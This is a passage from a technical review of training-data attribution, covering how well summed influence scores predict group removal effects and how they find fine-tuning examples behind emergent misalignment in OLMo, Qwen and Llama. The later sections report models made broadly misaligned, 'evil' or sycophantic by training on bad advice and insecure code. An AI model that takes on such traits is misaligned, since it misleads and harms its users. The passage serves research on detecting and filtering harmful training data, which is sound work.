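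The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 50 removals, calculated for each test passage, averaged 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradients. The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, come from resampling the test passages, so they do not show how much the results would change with another 50 removals or other seeds.

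A correlation of 0.4 shows that the scores contain information about single documents, but either poor predictions or noisy measurements could be keeping it that low. If half of the variance in the measured effects were still noise after averaging over 50 seeds, the scores' correlation with the true effects would be about 0.56. Comparing the effects measured on two halves of the seeds would estimate this noise.

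In the group-removal experiment, Li and colleagues used the LoRIF and LoGRA rankings to delete as few as 128 and as many as a quarter of the 232,585 training passages. The table gives the change in perplexity on the ten test passages relative to training on the full set. The last column gives the LoRIF change minus the LoGRA change, with a 95% interval.

| Deleted passages | LoRIF | LoGRA | Difference |
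|---|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Top 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | +0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| Top 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | +0.24 (−0.06 to 0.58) |
| Top 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | +0.40 (0.02 to 0.86) |
| Bottom 128 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| Bottom 1% | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.02) |
| Bottom 10% | −2.65 | −2.50 | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08) |
| Bottom 25% | −4.25 | −4.14 | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.06) |

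Both rankings clearly work, because deleting from the top and from the bottom changed perplexity in opposite directions at every deletion size. The top-ranked passages also had the largest individual effects, since deleting 1% of the passages instead of 128 removed 18 times as many but only about tripled the change.

The evidence that LoRIF ranks passages better than LoGRA is weaker. Four of the eight intervals exclude zero, but after correcting for eight comparisons, only the differences for the bottom 10% and 25% would clearly remain significant, and both are small compared with the effects themselves.

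### Reporting a null result

"No significant change" can mean that deleting the documents does almost nothing or that the test was too noisy to detect a large effect. A confidence interval distinguishes the two. The one-run design in the table of designs above has a standard error of 5.6 points. If the measured rate falls by 1 point, the 95% interval runs from a rise of 10 points to a drop of 12, so the test could have missed a drop of up to 12 points. With 12 runs and 176 prompts, the same result gives an interval from a rise of 2 points to a drop of 4, which rules out any large reduction.

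Experimenters should decide before the test how small an effect would still matter, and call a null result informative only if the whole interval for the effect lies below that size. Null results on broad assistant behaviors especially need such a bound. The comparison of LoRIF and LoGRA on the top 128 passages is a good example of an informative null result, because the interval limits the difference between the methods to about 0.09 in either direction, roughly a tenth of the effect of deleting the passages.

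Rates near zero need a different calculation, because the usual standard error becomes zero when no answer shows the behavior. If none of 440 independent answers shows it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/440, or 0.7%. If the answers to each prompt are always alike, there are only 44 independent observations, one per prompt, and the bound rises to about 7%.

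## Predicting the effect of removing many documents from individual scores

A removal test deletes hundreds or thousands of documents together, but attribution methods score documents one at a time. Experimenters usually predict the effect of deleting a group by adding up its members' scores. The sum can be wrong even if every individual score is right, because the effect of deleting one document depends on which others remain.

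### Why the prediction is a sum

Suppose every document in a group S has weight 1 − t in the training loss, while all other documents keep a weight of 1. At t = 0 the model trains on everything, and at t = 1 the group is gone. Let q(t) be the value of the measurement function after training with these weights. The actual group effect is q(1) − q(0), and measuring it requires retraining. Influence functions estimate the slope q′(0) without retraining, and the predicted group effect assumes that q keeps this slope all the way to t = 1:

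predicted group effect = q′(0) = −(1/N) × Σ score(z), summed over the documents z in S

The predicted effect of removing a group of documents is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one, because the group's gradient is the sum of its members' gradients and the influence formula multiplies each gradient by the same behavior gradient and inverse Hessian. The effects don't add this way if the measured quantity depends on which documents are removed, as when experimenters measure the model's loss on the removed documents.

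The sum of individual scores might predict the sign of a change, the order of changes across several groups, or the size of each change, and it can get one of these right and another wrong. If the sums for three groups predict changes of −1, −2 and −3 and the measured changes are −5, −10 and −15, the signs and order are right, but each predicted change is a fifth of the measured size. The right sign is enough to check that top-ranked documents raise a behavior, and the right order is enough to compare slices of a ranking, but working out how many documents to delete to halve a behavior requires the right size.

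### A large test on logistic regression

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compares predicted and actual group effects for logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of input features into a probability. With a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so the influence formula's assumptions hold and retraining adds no noise. The errors therefore come almost entirely from extending the formula's straight-line estimate to the removal of a whole group.

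The five datasets had between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples and covered hospital readmissions, spam, two kinds of image, and statements about chemicals and diseases. From each dataset, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Deleting random examples usually changes a model little, so to try to make the predictions fail, they built most of the groups from examples that had something in common. The examples in these groups shared a feature value, had similar features or gradients, or all had a large influence in the same direction on one test example.

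The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and the three quantities measured: the model's prediction for a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the deleted examples. The predicted effects usually had the right sign, but their sizes were much less accurate than their ranking and usually too small. They were not consistently too small for groups whose deletion lowered the test loss, likely because the loss flattens out as it approaches zero, so a large improvement in the model's prediction lowers it only a little.

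These correlations may overstate how well sums would rank the selections in a removal test. Larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, so a hundredfold range of group sizes raises the correlations by itself. A removal test compares selections of equal size, so group size cannot help rank them.

Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. The correlation was 1 for examples grouped by the hand-written rule that had labeled them, and between 0.77 and 0.86 for sentence pairs grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them.

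### Losing curvature along with the documents

Much of the underestimation comes from the Hessian. The influence formula uses the curvature of the loss on the full training set, but deleting a group also deletes the curvature that the group supplied. The one-step Newton approximation uses the curvature that remains:

straight-line shift in the weights = H⁻¹ g

Newton shift in the weights = (H − H_S)⁻¹ g

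Here g is the sum of the group's loss gradients, H is the curvature summed over all documents plus the penalty's contribution, and H_S is the group's part of H.

Suppose the total curvature in some direction is 25 units, and a group of documents contributes 20 of them. If the group's gradient in that direction is 10, the linear estimate of the shift is 10/25 = 0.4. Removing the group leaves only 5 units of curvature, so the Newton shift is 10/5 = 2, five times as large. For a squared-error loss, the Newton shift is exact.

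This error can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose a second group has a gradient of 12.5 in the same direction but supplies 5 of the 25 units. Its straight-line prediction is a shift of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the first group. Its actual shift is 12.5/20, or about 0.6, which is less than a third of the first group's actual shift.

The curvature lost with a group can even make the actual change opposite in sign to the predicted one. Suppose the behavior rises with the first weight and falls equally fast with the second, and the curvature is 25 along each. A group has gradients of 10 and 15, and supplies 20 of the 25 units of curvature along the first weight and almost none along the second. The predicted change is 10/25 − 15/25 = −0.2. Removing the group leaves a curvature of only 5 along the first weight, so the actual change is about 10/5 − 15/25 = +1.4.

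Koh and colleagues built synthetic datasets that produce both kinds of failure. They also proved that when a group consists of copies of one example, the Newton estimate of the change in a test prediction has the same sign as the straight-line estimate and is at least as large. It can be up to 1 + σ/λ times as large, where σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. On their real datasets, the Newton estimate was close to the actual effect, with the largest errors on the hospital data. They could not explain why the straight-line estimate ranked real groups so much better than their theory guaranteed, and they left open whether it would do so for neural networks.

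The example suggests that errors are likely to be large when only a few hundred documents teach the behavior being tested. Those documents may supply most of the curvature in the directions that control the behavior, and deleting all of them would then have a much larger effect than the sum of their scores.

### A second-order estimate of the weights

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a term that accounts for part of the lost curvature. In the example with 20 of 25 units, the group supplies a share of 0.8, and the correct multiplier is

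1/(1 − 0.8) = 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5

The straight line keeps only the first term of this series. If the group is a small fraction of the documents, the second-order estimate keeps approximately the first two terms, which gives 1.8. This is closer to the true value but still far too small when a group dominates a direction.

Basu and colleagues tested the estimate on logistic regression, using a synthetic dataset and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training examples. For random groups of digits, the second-order term made little difference when the groups were small, but it nearly always improved the estimate's correlation with retraining results by more than 40% when the groups contained more than 36% of the examples. For groups of the same digit, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size.

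These gains did not carry over to a small neural network with two hidden layers. Both the first-order and second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimate was only marginally better.

### The interaction term

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) keep the straight-line estimate of how the weights move but correct the estimate of how the measurement function responds. They do this because a network's trained weights may not change smoothly as documents count for less in training, while a measurement function such as a loss is smooth in the weights.

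Let u_z = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where H is again the average curvature. Deleting document z shifts the weights by about u_z/N, and adding another copy shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Let H_f be the Hessian of the measurement function, as opposed to the training loss. The estimates are

effect of removing S ≈ −(1/N) × Σ score(z) + (1/2N²) × Σ Σ κ(a, b)

effect of adding S ≈ +(1/N) × Σ score(z) + (1/2N²) × Σ Σ κ(a, b)

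κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b

The double sum runs over all pairs of documents in the group, including each document paired with itself. It has the same sign in both formulas because reversing a shift does not change its square. It also grows faster than the sum of the scores. Doubling a group of near-identical documents doubles the sum of the scores and quadruples the double sum.

If the measurement function is a loss that curves upward, κ is positive for two documents that move the weights in similar directions. Heo and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, κ is usually positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels. Adding several similar examples with the same label therefore brings diminishing returns, while a similar pair with different labels helps the classifier find the boundary between the classes.

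The interaction term and the lost curvature sometimes shift the error in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. The table shows the typical pattern for a coherent group of documents when the measured loss curves upward.

| Intervention | Actual shift in the weights, compared with the straight line | Actual response of the loss to that shift, compared with the straight line | Sum of the scores |
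|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that lower the loss | Larger | Larger | Underestimates the effect |
| Remove documents that raise the loss | Larger | Smaller | Could do either |
| Add documents that lower the loss | Smaller | Smaller | Overestimates the effect |
| Add documents that raise the loss | Smaller | Larger | Could do either |

The shift is smaller for addition because new documents add curvature. Adding a group with 20 units of curvature to a training set with 25 brings the total to 45, so the linear estimate overestimates the shift by a factor of 45/25 = 1.8. Koh and colleagues also note that underestimation becomes overestimation when experimenters add a group instead of removing one.

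When the measurement function is the log-likelihood of example answers, the top-ranked documents are those that lower the loss on these answers. The sum of their individual scores then tends to underestimate the effect of removing them and overestimate the effect of adding them. Neither tendency is guaranteed for a neural network, because its measured loss can curve downward in some directions.

Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model. Four used image classifiers: logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, a small network on pictures of clothing, and ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on photographs. The other two used small networks, one to predict the strength of concrete and one to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of 400 examples (100 for the small concrete dataset), each containing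 a random example and its nearest neighbors by model output. They deleted each group, retrained the model from scratch and measured the change in average test loss.

Across the six combinations, the rank correlation between the plain sum and the actual effect ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six and improved on the plain sum by up to 0.67. The groups for each combination were the same size, so differences in size cannot explain the result. The second-order term of Basu and colleagues gave unstable results on the same tests. Using both corrections together gave either about the same correlation as the interaction term alone or a substantially lower one.

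### Choosing instruction data for Llama

Heo and colleagues also used the interaction term to choose training data. They picked one example at a time, favoring examples that should lower the target loss and penalizing those whose effects overlap with those of examples already picked. From a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples, they selected 13,534 (5%) for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The first-order baseline used the same gradients and curvature but took the examples with the highest scores. RDS+ ranks examples by the similarity of hidden states, and NV-Embed is a separate text-embedding model. The table gives averages over five seeds.

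| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | ECQA | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 90.0 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| First-order influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 77.4 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 90.1 | 62.1 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 88.7 | 52.2 | 75.1 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
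| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 89.0 | 53.9 | 75.1 | 71.8 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| With interaction term | 52.7 | 30.9 | 90.4 | 63.4 | 79.4 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The interaction term gave the best result on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. Both similarity methods did better than the interaction term on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Heo and colleagues suggest that the problems are so alike that finding similar text is enough.

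Selecting the highest first-order scores did worse than random selection on six tasks. The two influence methods differed only in the interaction term, so the first-order scores evidently contained useful information that was lost by taking only the top of the ranking. A smaller experiment on handwritten digits illustrates the problem, because small selections made by highest first-order score came from only a few of the ten digits, while those made with the interaction term were about as varied as random ones.

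Penalizing overlap improved selection in these experiments. Heo and colleagues did not compare predicted and actual changes for Llama, so the results don't show whether the formula predicts the size of the effect at this scale. The tasks also measured ability rather than how often the model shows a behavior. The correction takes little compute. First-order influence and the version with the interaction term each took about 31 GPU-hours in total, compared with 315 for LESS. The selection step with the interaction term took 0.07 of those GPU-hours per task.

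### Random subsets and top-ranked groups

Researchers most often evaluate sums of scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, each usually containing half of it, and train models on each subset. For each test example, they compute the rank correlation across subsets between the sum of the included documents' scores and the measured output. They then average these correlations over many test examples.

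Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, obtained an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, averaging the scores from ten models and the outputs of five training runs per subset. Noise between runs lowers the LDS even if the predictions are perfect. If λ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets, averaging R runs multiplies an ordinary (Pearson) correlation by

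1/√(1 + λ/R)

The rank correlation falls by a similar factor. For GPT-2, λ was typically 0.39, which gives a factor of 0.96 with five runs. Without this noise, the LDS would have been about 0.48, so errors in the predictions cause most of the shortfall from 1. For ResNet-9, λ was typically 3.43, and even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset.

A high LDS would still not show that the sum works for top-ranked documents, because testing on random subsets hides the effect of lost curvature. Removing a random half of the data removes about half the curvature in every direction. The sum is then wrong by a similar factor for every subset, and a shared factor does not affect a correlation. Removing top-ranked documents, however, can remove 80% of the curvature in one direction and almost none in another.

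Random subsets also have total scores much closer to zero than top-ranked subsets do. Suppose 10,000 documents have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total score of 500 random documents is typically within about 22 of zero, while the top 500 total about 1,030. An evaluation on random subsets of this size would test the straight line over a range about 47 times narrower than the range a removal test covers.

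Documents reach the top of a ranking partly because their true influence is high and partly because the method overestimated it. If errors account for half of the variance in the scores and both parts follow bell curves, the true influence of the top-ranked documents averages only half of their scores. Summing the scores then overestimates the effect of removing the documents, even if their true effects add up perfectly. Lost curvature causes an error in the opposite direction, so the sum can be about right because the two errors cancel. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives the distribution of influence for sets chosen to be as influential as possible and finds that it follows extreme-value statistics, so comparing such a set with random ones is misleading.

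The documents with the highest individual scores may not form the most influential group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows this with small regression examples. In one, two data points far from the fitted line have the largest individual effects, but another pair with unusual input values has the largest joint effect. In another, removing the two highest-ranked points together changes the model less than removing one of them.

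A fairer evaluation would compare predicted and actual effects for several groups from the top of the ranking. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) builds suitable groups in its tests on logistic regression. It forms a group of k examples by randomly choosing half of the top 2k, then deletes that group from the training data. Repeating the draw gives many highly ranked groups of equal size, so experimenters can check whether the summed scores rank the groups in the order of their actual effects.

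### When many documents teach the same thing

Redundancy is the hardest case for scores computed one document at a time. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a simple example with four groups of documents, where the model shows the behavior only if its training data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For instance, groups 1 and 2 might each teach a model to recognize dangerous requests, while groups 3 and 4 each teach it how to refuse.

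When all four groups are present, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero. Removing groups 1 and 3 also changes nothing, but removing groups 1 and 2 eliminates the behavior. Because the four groups play equivalent roles, they must receive the same score, which gives every pair the same sum. No set of individual scores can therefore predict both results by adding scores together.

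To study redundancy in language models, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. One task taught new constant functions, such as one that always returns "v2". They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of a fact's N documents appeared among the N highest-ranked.

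With 50 functions, a random ranking would achieve 2% regardless of the number of documents per function. As that number rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole text diluted it. The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss and the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), are related by

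gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model has learned a fact well enough to assign probability 0.99 to the token that states it, the factor 1 − p is only 0.01, so that token contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Redundancy probably strengthens this effect, because training on other documents that state the fact has already raised the token's probability.

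If 50 documents state the same fact, a near-zero score for one of them may be correct, since the model would still learn the fact from the other 49. But it is a mistake to use that score to predict the effect of removing all 50. Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the average share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

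They also tested removal on an existing fact-tracing dataset by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. The table shows how much accuracy fell when they deleted the most documents.

| Method | Original scores | With log-odds gradients | With log-odds gradients and only the top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% | n/a |
| Gradient dot product | 7% | n/a | 23% |
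| EK-FAC | 30% | n/a | 46% |

Log-odds gradients improved all three methods at every number of deletions. Keeping only the top tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction. Because the training runs still minimized cross-entropy, the log-odds scores no longer estimate the effect of removing one document, but they work better for choosing documents to remove together.

### Datamodels

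Experimenters can also learn document scores from retraining. A linear datamodel predicts a model's output from a list of which documents were in its training set:

predicted output = b + Σ c(z), summed over the documents z in the training set

*DM-MPPI* (2025), which applies the technique to controlling robots and other machines, describes the fitting procedure. Researchers train models on many random subsets, including each document with a fixed probability, and record each model's output. They then fit the coefficients with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

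The coefficients reflect effects across many training sets, whereas influence functions extrapolate from the full set. This can help when documents are redundant. Suppose either of two documents is enough to produce a behavior. Removing one from the full training set changes nothing, so its influence is zero. In random halves of the data, however, each document matters whenever the other is missing, which happens half the time. Each gets a coefficient of 0.5, and their sum of 1 correctly predicts that removing both eliminates the behavior.

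The advantage disappears when there is more redundancy. If any one of ten documents is enough, a document matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in about one in 512 random halves of the data. The ten coefficients then add to about 0.02, although removing all ten documents would have an effect of 1. Training on random tenths of the data instead raises each coefficient to about 0.39, and their sum of 3.9 is almost four times too large. No single subset size suits every level of redundancy, because the prediction is still a sum.

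### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slope q′(0) exactly. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the same documents always produce the same model. Starting from the finished model's measurement function, the algorithm works backwards through every update and adds up the effects that a small change in each document's weight would have had on the result. It uses no approximate Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

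Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's scores by deleting random sets of documents and retraining with everything else fixed. When they deleted 1% of the instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. For ResNet-9, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. Unlike those methods, MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well. Some of the difference comes from the test itself, which measured one particular training run, while the older methods are designed to predict the average over many runs.

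MAGIC still adds up individual scores, so its success shows that sums can predict the effect of small random deletions very well if the derivatives are exact, and that much of the error in other methods comes from approximating those derivatives. The correlation fell when the deletions grew to 20% of the data, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to the true effect departing from the linear approximation. They tested only random deletions, so the results do not show how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing top-ranked documents, even when they make up only 1% of the data.

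Each measurement function requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is a serious limitation when explaining thousands of separate answers, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a way to handle many questions together. The limitation matters less for a behavior, because an average over hundreds of example answers is a single measurement function.

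The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the documents' weights, but many standard training procedures don't respond this way. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the first few hundred updates as a fixed starting point was enough to solve this problem, but the scores then leave out the effect of those updates.

### The bend in the rate

Even a perfect prediction of the measurement function can give a poor prediction of the behavior rate, because a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A common way to describe this limit uses log-odds:

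log-odds = log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the rate

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and equal steps in log-odds change the rate less as it approaches 0% or 100%. At rate r, a small change in log-odds changes the rate by r(1 − r) times that amount. The straight line has the slope at the starting rate, however far the log-odds move.

| Starting rate | Change in log-odds | New rate | Straight-line prediction |
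|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.2 | 40% | 40% |
| 45% | −1 | 23% | 20% |
| 45% | −3 | 4% | −29% |
| 98% | −3 | 71% | 92% |
| 2% | +3 | 29% | 8% |

The straight line is accurate for a drop from 45% to 40%, as in Paulo and colleagues' career-advice experiment, but it predicts a negative rate for a fall of 3 in log-odds.

The direction of the error depends on the starting rate. The straight line overestimates a large drop from 45% but underestimates a large drop from 98%, which matters for behaviors that most of the dataset teaches. It also underestimates a large rise from 2%, the kind of change a fine-tuning test is meant to detect. The sum of the scores can therefore underestimate how much added documents raise the rate, even when it overestimates how much they raise the log-likelihood of example answers.

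Experimenters can reduce the problem by dividing the predicted change in the rate r by r(1 − r), which turns it into a change in log-odds, and converting the result back into a rate. But an average rate can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose the model shows the behavior 88% of the time on half of the prompts and 2% of the time on the other half, for an average of 45%. A small change in log-odds on every prompt then moves the average only a quarter as far as it would if every prompt had a rate of 45%. If the log-odds fall by 3 on every prompt, the average drops to 13%, whereas it would drop to 4% if every prompt had started at 45%.

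Converting separately for each prompt avoids this error but requires more samples. With ten answers per prompt, many measured rates will be exactly 0% or 100%, where the log-odds are infinite.

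## Results on narrow harmful fine-tuning sets

Paulo and colleagues mainly studied datasets in which every example is harmful. A ranking of such a dataset is only useful if it separates the examples that matter most from the rest. Kowal and colleagues studied mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. If half of the examples are harmless, a method can also do well just by finding the harmful ones.

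### Ranking bad career advice

The data came from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned.

Paulo and colleagues used the bad advice on cars, careers and education. They trained on 5,900 examples from each field and kept 100 for evaluation. Their main model was the developers' supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, which they trained for one epoch with LoRA. Before this training, the judge rated over 95% of the model's answers as aligned. After training on the career advice, about 45% of its answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned.

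They then removed a fifth of the career advice in several ways and retrained, with 12 runs per condition. They also ranked the examples with the safety classifier WildGuard.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Top fifth by influence | about 40% |
| Bottom fifth by influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth by WildGuard | no significant change |
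| Least harmful fifth by WildGuard | about 47% |

The drop from 45% to 40% is modest evidence by itself, since it is little more than two standard errors under the variances assumed earlier for 12 runs and 44 prompts. The gap of almost 15 points between removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked documents is much stronger evidence. This gap was also larger for influence scores than for WildGuard on the other two datasets. Gradient cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, while ranking by answer length or training loss had little or no predictive value.

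The rise after removing the bottom fifth is surprising because those examples are harmful too. A model trained only on low-scoring examples still becomes misaligned, though less so. The likely explanation is that an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. If a dataset mixes absurd advice with mildly poor advice, the model learns to give both, and removing the mildly poor advice makes absurd answers more common. The same mild example would make a well-behaved model worse, but influence scores describe its effect on the misaligned model, where it may well reduce misalignment.

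### Training on a small selection

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned on different 5% selections of the data, each with 295 examples, or about 19 updates at their batch size. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on the selection. Adding more examples to a small selection lowered the rate, so even a random 5% gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset.

The ten-slice test gave a similarly wide range. The top tenth of the ranking produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the bottom tenth produced one about 20 points lower.

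Some of the difference comes from how well each selection teaches the narrow task. Within the field the model was trained on, about 95% of its answers were misaligned after training on the full dataset, compared with slightly below 80% after training on the lowest-scoring fifth. Low-scoring examples therefore teach bad career advice less effectively, and they also cause less misalignment on other subjects. A selection that taught the narrow task equally well but caused less misalignment on other subjects would be more informative about emergent misalignment itself.

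### Scoring with some of the prompts

For the half-prompt check mentioned earlier, Paulo and colleagues ran the ten-slice test with scores computed from 22, 36 and all 44 prompts. The relationship between score and misalignment rate stayed very similar across these prompt counts on all three datasets.

Another check used only one category of prompts for scoring. The categories were everyday personal advice, safety, and questions about the model's persona and worldview. Scores from one category also predicted misalignment in the others, though slightly less well than scores from the matching category. This is better evidence of generalization than the half-prompt check because no prompts from the other categories contributed to the scores. If the ranking reflected only resemblance to the safety questions, it should not predict how the model answers "If you were ruler of the world, what would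 you do?"

### WildGuard as a control

WildGuard labels every example in the bad-advice datasets as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by the probability it assigns to that label. In the ten-slice test, the misalignment rate rose with this probability, though usually less steeply than with influence.

The comparison shows that influence scores contain information that WildGuard's probabilities lack, but a better judge might close the gap. WildGuard's developers built it to separate harmful from harmless text and did not calibrate its probabilities to grade career advice by severity. Epifano describes an earlier project by several of the same researchers that tested removal on bad medical advice. In that project, removing the top-ranked examples reduced misalignment about as much as removing those that a safety classifier flagged.

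In Paulo and colleagues' test with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The AUC is the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one. The experimenters trained on examples from the two ends of each ranking, where 100% of WildGuard's selections and 96% of EK-FAC's were correct.

The main text first describes EK-FAC and WildGuard as equally good at changing the misalignment rate, then describes EK-FAC as better. The appendix results slightly favor EK-FAC. Removing EK-FAC's top fifth left a slightly lower misalignment rate than removing WildGuard's, even though WildGuard's contained more bad examples. The bad examples in EK-FAC's top fifth must have contributed more to the misalignment on average, or some of the good examples in it must have contributed too.

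Training on a random fifth of the mixture made the model misaligned, but training on the fifth that either method ranked lowest did not. The bottom of an influence ranking can therefore be safe to train on if the dataset contains enough good advice to fill it, but the entirely harmful datasets had none.

### Rankings from other models

Scoring training documents with a large model takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a ranking from a small model also worked for a larger one. Paulo and colleagues tested this with ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used gradient cosine similarity because it is much faster than EK-FAC.

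For all ten models, removing the top fifth by the model's own scores gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the bottom fifth, though the gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo. If the scores contained no information, all ten models would show this result in only about one in a thousand experiments. That calculation treats the models as independent, although they share training data and evaluation prompts.

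Different models often ranked the examples differently. On the car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations. Scores from different training runs of the same model agreed much more closely, so run-to-run noise cannot explain most of the disagreement between models.

When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores and retrained it, the gap between removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked data was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. They found the same for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Other models' scores still had predictive value, but they did not clearly transfer better within a model family than across families. Transfer could also work better in one direction than in the other, and a source model closer in size to the target was not always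 better.

These results seem to conflict with those of Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of several sizes on ten data distributions and compared their losses on six test sets. Across the distributions, the losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train. Even when small models did no better than guessing on a task, their losses could predict how a change of data would affect a larger model's loss on it. The losses of the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable predictors on two question-answering tests.

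The experiments differ in both their data and their models. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the whole training distribution, for example from Wikipedia to another source, and such distributions differ much more than two pieces of bad career advice do. They also trained similar models from scratch on the same data, whereas Paulo and colleagues started from models that had different pretraining and had already been trained as assistants. The same bad answer may be close to what one model would already say and unusual for another, so the two may learn different things from it.

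Khaddaj and colleagues also scored individual training examples for image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's losses almost as well as scores from the large network itself, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both values are low, so both rankings could contain many errors. Given Paulo and colleagues' results, it is safer to choose examples that affect emergent misalignment using scores from the model whose data will be filtered.

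### Concept Influence on half-harmful data

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme political opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and wrong solutions to the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A judge graded the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. The outcome is an average grade, not a behavior rate. An average of 10 could mean that every answer is slightly evil or that a tenth of them are extremely evil.

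They compared influence functions with three methods that use a probe for the trait. They computed the influence functions with EK-FAC, using the fine-tuned model's answers that show the trait most strongly. Concept Influence keeps the influence formula but measures the activation along the probe. Vector Filter and Projection Difference are the simplified projection methods described earlier. Vector Filter uses only an example's activation along the probe, while Projection Difference subtracts the activation along the probe for the model's original answer.

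In every setting that Kowal and colleagues describe, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected subset.

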